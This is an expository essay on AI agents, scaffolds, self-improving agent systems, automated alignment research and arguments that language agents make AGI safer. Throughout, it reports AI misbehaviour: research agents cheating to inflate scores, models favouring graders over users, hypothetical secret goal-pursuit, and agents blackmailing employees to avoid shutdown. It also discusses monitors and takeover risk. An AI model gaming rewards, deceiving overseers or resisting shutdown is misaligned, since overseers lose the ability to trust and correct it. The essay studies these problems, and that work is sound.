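Companies design those products to work with a person who checks in, but METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work for a nonexistent user. With some adjustments, the products might have done moderately better. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that the choice of scaffold changed a given model's success rate by at most 8 points. However, it changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, so one scaffold can be far more expensive to use than another with a similar success rate.

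### Do hand-built scaffolds matter less as models improve?

Some evidence suggests that the choice of scaffold matters less with stronger models. In the survey's software results, scaffolds differed by 15.6 points with GPT-4o but only 4.4 points with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. In Liu's experiment, the harm from adding too many scaffold parts shrank with a larger Llama model and disappeared with Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored almost the same in every combination tested. Rodionov's specialized scaffold beat the agent told to stop and report by 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and by 7 points with Sol at maximum effort.

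Developers of small models have had similar experiences. Tufa Labs won first place in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) with an agent that writes its own code, and reported that its team's handmade tools hurt performance. The third-place entry included software to generate several possible moves and choose among them, but its best run had that software turned off.

But a shrinking gap can be misleading when scores approach 100 percent, because little room remains for any scaffold to help. Measured by how much of the shortfall from a perfect score it eliminated, Rodionov's specialized scaffold mattered more for the stronger model. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the agent told to stop and report was 65 points short, and the specialized scaffold made up 28 percent of that. With Sol at maximum effort, the agent was only 9 points short, and the scaffold made up 76 percent.

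Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. In predictions published beforehand, he expected the most capable models to depend least on the scaffold. On the harder tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest difference, 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5 showed only 6.

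Starace's figure for Opus excludes attempts that a software fault ruined. If those count as failures, the difference falls to 14 points. His simplest scaffold also had different tools from the others, which could account for part of the difference. Still, the results don't support a general rule that better models need less help. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that specialist scaffolds can beat a general one, but they had too little data over time to identify a trend.

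How much a scaffold helps a strong model probably depends on what the scaffold provides. A strong model can often write its own plan, invent a notation or build a small simulator, so a developer's version of these becomes less useful and may get in the way. But even a strong model can't recover moves that the scaffold has deleted, or run a program without somewhere to run it. Better memory raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort, even though Astra was the most capable model ARC Prize had tested.

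Models are also becoming able to write scaffolds. In ReCreate's main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 revised GPT-5 mini's scaffold after reading records of its successes and failures. For instance, it could add a rule to test a statistical model on data held back from training, which the agent could already do but often skipped. Across 13 sets of tasks in software, data science, mathematics and digital assistance, the revised agents averaged 66.2 percent, compared with 60.1 percent for the best human-designed method. When GPT-5 mini revised the scaffold instead, it scored lower than the human designs in most fields. Scaffolds may therefore remain important even as people write less of them, but only if the models that write them are already good.

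## How agents help to build more general models

An agent can help produce a more general model without being general itself. For example, a coding agent that misreads a neon sign can still write the software that trains a model with better vision. Agents can contribute in three ways: developers train models on agents' attempts at tasks, agents rewrite their own scaffolds, and agents carry out AI research.

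### Training on an agent's own attempts

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights according to how well its actions worked. To train a coding agent, for example, developers can prepare a program with a known bug and a set of tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The model works inside a scaffold that lets it read files, edit code and run the program. When it stops, the attempt gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

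In one common method, the model tries the same task, such as fixing a bug, several times, and the training program compares each reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt scores +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. The program then changes the weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to fix the bug. Over many tasks, a habit such as rerunning the tests after each edit appears more often in successful attempts, so training strengthens it. The same process can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers want.

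If all 16 attempts at a task fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the task. For a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 contain a success. If a better scaffold raises the success rate to one in ten, about 81 percent do. A scaffold can therefore help to produce a better model even if developers later remove the scaffold.

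Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, that the later stages of training now use about as much computing power as general pretraining (learning to predict text), or more. These stages often consist of artificial tasks for reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues also see this training as a possible answer to the shortage of new human writing, because agents in simulated environments generate more data whenever developers add computing power.

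More practice doesn't necessarily make a model more general. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by repeatedly training on the results of its own search, but it learned only board games. Language models start out far broader, and developers can train them on thousands of different tasks. Even so, GPT-6 Astra got much better at learning unfamiliar games without improving on a broad index of model performance, so improvement in one area may not carry over to many others.

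### Skills that moved from the scaffold into the model

Several skills that now seem built into models began as scaffold techniques. Around 2022, researchers found that models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when prompted to write out the steps. Companies later trained models by rewarding correct answers reached after long reasoning, and current models reason this way without being prompted to.

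Early scaffolds also had to include instructions in the prompt for requesting a calculator or a web search, then scan the model's text for a correctly formatted request. Companies now train models to make these requests. Training has also begun to cover compaction. At first, scaffolds only prompted the model to summarize a long history, which it had not been trained to do for its own later use. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to keep working through compaction.

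The scaffold still runs the search and removes the old text, but the model is now trained to choose what to search for and what to put in the summary.

Developers can use the results a model produces with a scaffold to train the next model, which weakens the argument that a scaffold can't supply what a model lacks. Suppose a model can multiply 30-digit numbers only when a scaffold takes it through the calculation line by line. A developer can train the next model on the correct results, and that model may no longer need the scaffold. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, which used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone and then trained the network to choose them. The method works only if the scaffolded model succeeds at least sometimes and the developer can tell when it has.

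### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. For real AI systems such proofs are practically impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. They started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files, and repeated these steps 80 times:

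1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
2. The parent reviews the logs from its own coding tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

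The best agent solved 50 percent of the real software problems in SWE-bench, up from 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools, for instance, so they could change one line without replacing the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one.

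The archive was useful because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. The score dropped twice along the line of descent to the best SWE-bench agent. Agents improved less when the experimenters removed the archive, or when the original agent had to make all the changes.

Picking the best of 80 agents also selects for luck. The top agent on Polyglot scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark.

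The agents could change their prompts, tools and working procedures, but not the selection program, the tests or the model's weights. To find out how much the gains depended on the model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the SWE-bench search, Zhang and colleagues put two other models into the original and final scaffolds:

| Model | Original scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
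| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The new scaffold helped every model, but its success rate still varied by 26.5 points depending on which model it used. The automated search also started from a deliberately basic agent, and after two weeks the final agent did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the human-built scaffold mentioned earlier. Switching to Claude Opus 4 in that human-built scaffold brought a further large gain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model limits their system. They suggest that agents might one day rewrite the code that trains the model, but that was too expensive to try.

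The Darwin Gödel Machine also depends on agents getting better at editing their own code as they get better at coding. Getting better at poetry would not have the same effect. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets agents also rewrite the part of the program that proposes improvements, and tests this on coding, designing rewards for a simulated robot, and predicting which research papers a conference would accept.

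On the papers, the score rose from zero to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for an existing human-designed reviewer. The zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted by hand scored 59 percent, and the difference from 71 percent was not statistically significant.

Some of the agents' knowledge of how to improve an agent carried over to a field they had not practiced. During the earlier tasks, they had added a lasting memory and a record of which changes helped. Zhang and colleagues then gave these agents 50 rounds to build a grader for olympiad mathematics. The agents built much better graders than they started with, while the original agent typically made no progress. The researchers still used fixed models, and people supplied the tasks and the scoring. They say they have not shown that improvement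 can accelerate itself.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other systems that vary the method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools during a job. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that as self-improvement becomes more open-ended, it gets harder to keep the system from degenerating.

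None of this produces a more general model by itself. To produce one, agents would have to change how developers train models, which is the work of AI researchers.

### How much of the work agents do

Agents already write most of the code at some of the companies that build models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September 2026 the share was over 90 percent, according to a stock-market filing described in Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). At Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code in April 2026, with engineers approving it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

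Agents do a smaller share of research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

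The amount of code greatly overstates the effect on progress. Anthropic's filing says each engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day in the summer of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose a ten-week project consists of five weeks of coding and five weeks of choosing experiments and waiting for results. If the coding goes 45 times as fast, the project still takes just over five weeks, so the overall speedup is only about twofold. People are also a bottleneck. Anthropic's agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

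When the goal is fixed, agents can be much faster than people. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic also asked models what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. This doesn't show that the model has better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had gone wrong.

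### Automating research on alignment

Some of the most detailed evidence about automated research comes from work on making models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and made-up claims, in models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results. A method's score combined three to five tests, and it was zero if the method failed to improve the result on any one of them. The researchers used an additional test, which the agents never saw, to check whether an improvement was real.

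The leading methods reduced all ten problems on the hidden test, and the methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

The comparison with humans is limited because the two groups worked under different conditions. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct. The models also became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by around 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost abilities could detect only drops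 larger than about 11 to 13 points, so some of the safety gains may have come with a loss of ability that the experiment was too small to measure reliably.

A second experiment comes closer to supporting the claim that agentic AI is a bridge to general intelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it produced 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The weaker model did help to train a stronger one, but the training improved the stronger model's behavior without expanding what it could do.

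In all these experiments, people decided what to work on and how to measure success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could do part of that job by choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. It used 92 pairs in which experienced researchers had given the two proposals clearly different scores and were confident in those scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human experts. A model guessing at random would have about a 4 percent chance of reaching 60 percent, so with many models tested, even the top score may be partly due to luck.

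Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. But people find the task hard too. Estimated human agreement was only 53 percent before the researchers discussed the proposals and Baig and colleagues filtered out the uncertain cases.

### Can the process speed itself up?

If AI makes AI research faster, the resulting systems may make it faster still. Genewein and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement and describe three forms, using terms from evolution. In the "genetic" form, AI improves the code and designs of later systems, including their chips. In the "memetic" form, it produces proofs, tools, notes and training data that later systems can use. In the "cooperative" form, groups of agents specialize, work more efficiently and use the resources they save to grow. Genewein and colleagues think most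 gains from today's groups of agents come from parallel work rather than specialization, which fits the finding that larger teams mostly add speed.

Whether improvement accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in one year. If each further doubling requires the same amount of work, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and infinitely many would fit into two years. That is physically impossible, so progress would have to slow at some point. If each doubling instead requires twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each requires four times as much work as the last, the doublings take one year, two years and then four, and the acceleration fades.

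Nobody knows which case describes AI research. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they argue that companies can copy artificial researchers much faster than universities can train human ones. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months.

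But more researchers also need to run more experiments, which compete with large training runs for scarce computers. Building more chips takes time, even if they are designed quickly. Genewein and colleagues conclude that self-improvement could fizzle out or accelerate, and that weak versions of it are probably already happening. Their report is mainly about the step from AGI to superintelligence, but these weak versions don't require AGI, so they could help bring AGI about.

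### Where success is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, the Darwin Gödel Machine needs a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues' agents needed a score. Critics can therefore argue that all these methods will produce models that excel at tasks with checkable results but stop improving at other tasks. AI agents have failed to write acceptable papers in open-ended research, which supports this argument, as does TASTE.

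Ding and Wang argue that the real shortage is of independent evidence, not text or computing power. A model can generate unlimited claims about whether a supplier has a part in stock, but only the supplier's records or a delivery can show which are true. They want agents to learn from commercial transactions, which would suit their employer, Alibaba, but their point about evidence holds even without that solution.

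A flawed test can be worse than none, because agents that try thousands of approaches are likely to find the flaw. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem. They point out that nobody knows how to design a practical test of general intelligence beyond the human level, and that self-improvement may stall or degenerate without one. Even in Chen and colleagues' fairly well-guarded experiment, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of the cheating agents retrained the same model, hoping for a luckier score.

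Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly by making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely through brilliant ideas. Agents can do more and more of this work. Even if its model Claude never develops good research judgment, the company argues, each person could direct far more work than before. This argument is plausible for the kinds of progress that companies already know how to measure.

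Many of the abilities that models still lack are easy to test. A developer can check whether a model names the right color on a neon sign, or whether it still remembers today's correction next week. Agents could search for training methods that improve vision or memory even if they are bad at choosing research topics. Judgment about open-ended work is harder to improve this way, because testing it would require the judgment that is missing.

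Human opinions can sometimes serve as a test. The *Hyperagents* system learned to predict conference decisions because thousands of reviewers had already made them. But a system trained this way learns what reviewers accept, including their mistakes, and it has no obvious way to learn from opinions nobody has formed yet. Agents may therefore help fill many gaps in today's models but make little progress on judgment. That would satisfy only some definitions of AGI.

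### What a shorter route would mean for safety

If agents bring AGI sooner, people will have less time to make it safe, but the same agents could also do safety research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that this may be necessary, because making superintelligence safe could take an enormous amount of work and human researchers are slow and scarce. Whether AGI is safe therefore depends partly on whether agents speed up safety research as much as everything else.

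Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because improvements in capability usually give quicker feedback. They could test hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training. More serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them.

Automated safety research could also convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). The paper's forum version attributes this to errors that are hard to notice and related to each other. Ten studies by copies of one model may share a bad assumption, and a developer who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

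Reviewing the work is difficult as well. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often formed mistaken impressions, and the agents sometimes cheated openly to raise their scores.

Anthropic also warns in its own filing that its data on model progress arrive late, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it has happened. It says it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, Infobae reports. It is studying a policy change that would keep people in charge of that work.

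As a simple precaution, a company could wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its staff could look for problems during that time, before the model could affect the design of its successor. Two weeks is long enough for several 48-hour searches like those of Chen and colleagues, but probably too short to find failures that emerge only over many long jobs. One company's waiting period also would not stop competitors from using their own new models on the first day.

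## The argument that language agents are a safer route to general intelligence

A shorter route to AGI could still be safer if the resulting system were easier to control. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make the most detailed case for this in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They argue that people would be much less likely to lose control of an AGI that keeps its goals and plans in ordinary language, and they estimate that the rise of such systems cuts the risk about tenfold. Unlike Joshi, they identify a specific property of agents that might make them safer.

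### Goals in a text file

A language agent, in their sense, is a language model plus one or more files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. The scaffold gives these sentences to the model and carries out the plan the model writes. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with such agents in 2023. Each agent started with a written life story. The scaffold saved the agent's observations as sentences in a memory file, and the model (GPT-3.5) rated how important each memory was. The model also drew general conclusions from the memories and wrote a plan for each day, which it could revise during the day. One agent, Sam Moore, began the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading the neighbors to vote for him. Anyone could open the file and read Sam's plan.

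The argument has four steps:

1. If AGI is possible at all, developers can build it as a language agent.
2. A language agent's behavior follows from the goals and beliefs in its files.
3. People can therefore set its goals in plain language and read its plans, which eases three of the main problems in making AI safe.
4. Developers will probably use language agents widely, so the overall risk from AGI falls.

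Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons for the first step. Many people already expect language models to lead to AGI, and a language agent is a language model with more software around it. They also think of AGI as an agent that can make and carry out long, complex plans for many kinds of goals. Language agents can already plan for a wide range of goals because they reason in language. To become general, they would need better tools, more memory and a model that reasons well enough, and nothing in principle prevents these improvements. This is a modest version of the route claim, because developers might take another route even if language agents could lead to AGI.

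### Three problems that plain language might ease

The first problem is reward misspecification, which happens when a developer rewards something other than what they want. In 2017 Popov and colleagues tried to teach an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over, which raised the underside without any stacking. Another agent, playing a boat-racing game, got points for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

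With a language agent, the developer can write "put the red bricks on top of the blue ones." The model has learned enough about bricks and English to rule out flipping one over as a solution.

In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the agent learns a different goal that earns the same reward during training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in a world that had many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it collected keys it had no use for. They trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it tended to choose the gem. The agent could not have learned from its training whether color or shape mattered, but a developer can tell a language agent which one does.

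The third problem is uninterpretability. A neural network's output comes from calculations with vast numbers of weights, and people can rarely say why it produced one answer rather than another. In 2016, commentators thought the Go program AlphaGo had made a mistake on its 37th move in a match against a champion, but the move proved pivotal to its win. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that the model inside a language agent is just as opaque. But so is a human brain, and we still predict what people will do from what they believe and want. They think we can do the same with an agent whose beliefs and desires are stored in a file.

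The solutions to the first two problems depend on the common sense a model acquires in training. If that training includes rewards, a badly chosen reward can still distort how the model treats a well-written instruction. This looked like a fairly small concern in 2023, when models learned mostly by predicting text.

### Where the tenfold reduction comes from

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate that Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Assuming that someone builds AGI, Carlsmith gave these probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

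- Building AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder than building a similarly capable AGI that isn't safe in this way: 40 percent.
- Some AGI systems meet situations in which they do seek power: 65 percent.
- They gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently: 40 percent.
- This is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

Multiplying these gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099, or about 10 percent.

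Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents reduce the first probability "very substantially," because plain instructions make safe systems easier to build. They think the second falls "moderately" and the third as much as the first, because people can read a dangerous plan and stop it. If "very substantially" means by half and "moderately" means by a quarter, the overall risk is 0.20 × 0.49 × 0.20 × 0.95 ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percent. If they mean by a factor of ten and by half, it is 0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 percent. These are about fivefold and 200-fold reductions, and their headline figure of roughly tenfold lies between them.

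All three reductions depend on the same premise, that the text in the files governs what the agent does. They also depend on developers choosing this kind of agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their figures already allow for uncertainty about that choice, but they don't show how much. To see what difference it makes, suppose there is some chance that AGI will be a language agent that really follows its text, and that otherwise Carlsmith's 10 percent still applies:

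| Chance that AGI is a language agent that follows its text | Overall risk, smaller reductions | Overall risk, larger reductions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 0% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

If there is a 50 percent chance that AGI will be a language agent, it hardly matters which reading of "very substantially" is right. Even if language agents were perfectly safe, a tenfold reduction in risk would require that chance to be at least 90 percent. The estimate therefore depends mostly on confidence about what developers will build.

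Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect developers to prefer language agents because they are more capable than rival designs, easier to use and easier to explain. They also expect the safety benefits to attract investment. But they note that language agents might do badly at tasks that require practice or experimentation, which would give developers a reason to put more money into reinforcement learning.

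### Weaker models in better scaffolds

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, reached a similar view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He was defending the publication of test results for agents against critics who worried that it would speed up AI. He answered in part that progress in agents might be good for safety.

Christiano compared two ways to make AI more capable. A company can train a larger model end to end, adjusting the whole system according to its final results, regardless of how it reaches them. Or it can keep a weaker model and build a better scaffold that divides the work into steps people understand. An early agent such as AutoGPT pursued its goal through steps that a person would probably approve of, because the model had learned from what people write and approve. Nobody had to define success as a number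 that the agent could inflate. He also thought that a model was less likely to deceive its developers if it was smaller and they had designed more of the system by hand. So for a given level of ability, he preferred a system that relied more on its scaffold.

Christiano also argued that if companies neglected scaffolds, a later burst of investment could suddenly make existing models much more capable. Working on scaffolds early would leave fewer of those easy gains for later. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now would slow it by half a day later, and that a day of safety work later, with powerful systems to study, would be about as useful as two days now. On those guesses, the half day gained would make up for the day lost, even before counting any direct safety advantage. His support was tentative, and he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way of making AI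 safer.

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed dividing the work more thoroughly in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that companies could provide general ability without building a general agent, by offering many AI services that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could take on nearly any job people wanted done. If a city needed a bridge, one service could propose designs, another could test them and a third could estimate the cost. People would choose among the results, and no service would have the job of getting the bridge built.

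This resembles patchwork AGI, but the members of a patchwork are agents that can delegate and trade, while Drexler's services stop when their tasks are done. His proposal also relies on limits rather than readable text, so it could work even if every model were opaque. Its weak point is that someone has to connect the services, and customers who get tired of approving each step will pay for software that connects them automatically. Today's coding agents already do something similar when they search, edit and test for hours without a person linking the steps.

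Both proposals need developers to keep the parts small and the connections understandable, even when a larger and more opaque system would work better.

### Does the text control the agent?

When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument appeared online, one reader objected to the idea that an agent's design ties its stored sentences to its behavior. The reader imagined a scaffold that saves the opposite of every task and reverses it again before use, so the agent's file would contain "Do not write a poem" when it was about to write one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the words need not have their ordinary meanings. In their view, anyone who examines the software can work out how to translate them, which is enough to set the agent's goals and understand its plans.

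This deals with strange filing systems but not with the model. A scaffold can guarantee that a sentence reaches the model, but the model's weights determine what it does with the sentence, and nobody can read the weights the way they can read the sentence.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate this worry with a hypothetical agent built on an advanced model, "GPT-10," that has developed goals of its own. When the agent is asked to organize a Valentine's Day party, the model writes a plan that also secretly serves its own goals. They give several reasons to think this unlikely. Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead anyone. Its weights don't change while it is in use, so a long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could find it. Developers could also have an older model such as GPT-4 check every plan for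 danger and block any that fail. Or they could keep GPT-4 as the agent's own model and improve only the memory and tools around it.

These replies work well for Smallville, where the model's prompt might contain only a request to rate a memory's importance. They fit current coding agents less well, because the prompt includes a list of tools and the model has been trained on long sequences of its own actions. Developers have also built models far more capable than GPT-4.

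People can still inspect the agent's memory, but it is far too long for them to read in full. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 700 years to read everything that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote. Other models therefore have to do most of the reading, and they may share the agents' blind spots.

Some readers predicted in 2023 that companies would train models specifically to act as agents. The philosophers answered that such a system was quite different from what they called a language agent. They had claimed only that some designs were safer, not that every design would be safe. That answer defends the claim about Smallville-style agents but makes it less relevant. The further real systems depart from the definition, the lower the chance in the first column of the table.

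### What reinforcement learning changed

Christiano had a similar disagreement with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. In the comments on Christiano's post, Habryka predicted that companies would train agents end to end on complicated tasks, and called this "among the worst ways AI could develop" if people want systems that are easy to align. He thought it would move the planning inside the model, where nobody could audit it. Christiano replied that models did their most useful work by imitating human steps, and guessed that end-to-end training would change their performance marginally at most. He stressed that he was recommending better scaffolds, not end-to-end training.

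Christiano predicted that the gaps between a model's snap judgments, its answers after written reasoning, and its results with tools would grow. The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit that prediction well. But Habryka was right about how companies would build agents, since reinforcement learning is now a major part of training.

Reinforcement learning can reward an agent's actions rather than their results. Christiano suggested a "process-based" version, in which an overseer judges each action before anyone sees what it leads to. A coding agent would earn its reward when a reviewer found its edit sensible, perhaps after reading the agent's reasons, rather than when the program passed its tests. The agent would gain nothing from a trick that only helps it pass the tests, although it might still learn to write edits that merely look sensible. Developers have a strong incentive to reward outcomes instead,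 because running tests costs far less than paying people to review edits.

Rewarding a model for outcomes seems to affect more than its skill. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which side it took. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

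This is another case of reward misspecification, and instructions in a text file can't fix it. Even if the instruction is clear, a model that leans toward whatever would score well may not follow it when the two conflict. The experiment is a limited guide to products because the run included no safety training and the researchers had to create the conflict between grader and user themselves. It shows the direction in which this training pushed a model, but not how often released models behave this way.

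In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

The warning is consistent with his main claim from 2023, that agents made from weaker models and understandable steps are safer than equally capable systems trained end to end. He can still believe this while fearing the systems that companies actually built. But the warning conflicts with his guesses that end-to-end training would matter little and that agents could become about as useful as people before any serious gaming of rewards appeared. The cheating by DeepMind's mathematical agents and by Chen and colleagues' research agents counts against the second guess, though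 it is debatable whether those cases are serious in his sense. If both guesses were wrong, his argument is a reason to change how companies train agents, but no longer a reason to feel reassured by the agents they have.

### Do a model's answers predict its actions?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini often argue from a language model's knowledge. For example, they expect an agent built on GPT-4 not to hoard keys, because the model has learned that spare keys are useless once every chest is open. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) question this kind of inference in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. In many safety tests, researchers describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Treating the answer as evidence about an agent assumes that the model will behave the same way inside a scaffold.

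They illustrate the difference with a model that a company is about to replace. In the questionnaire version, the model reads in a short paragraph that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. It then has to say whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive a jumble of text: office messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about the new version and a list of files. Nobody would tell it that it faced a moral choice or give it a "yes" or "no" to select. Any attempt to copy itself would consist of many small actions, each of which might look harmless.

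Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe four differences. Agents receive longer and messier inputs, can take many more kinds of action, and respond to the results of earlier steps. The scaffold also changes how the model processes information, by prompting it to plan and giving it memory. They doubt that a model's answers will stay the same across differences this large, because even small changes in wording can alter them.

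Skeptics cite several experiments. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out when run as agents. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard training based on human ratings, it behaved well in chat tests but not on agentic tasks. Lynch and colleagues tested agents from all the leading providers and found that they blackmailed company employees to avoid being shut down in up to 96 percent of cases, even though nobody had asked them to do anything harmful.

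Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and say it remains unclear how large the gap between models and agents usually is. Training models inside scaffolds should help close the gap. But once a company sells access to a model, customers can put it into scaffolds the company has never seen, and good behavior in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

These findings weaken the inference from what a model knows to what an agent will do, but they don't directly refute the claim that people can read an agent's plans. A plan an agent writes during a job is much closer to its behavior than an answer to a hypothetical question. Even an agent that behaves badly may be fairly easy to stop if it first writes down what it intends to do.

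### How much readable reasoning reveals

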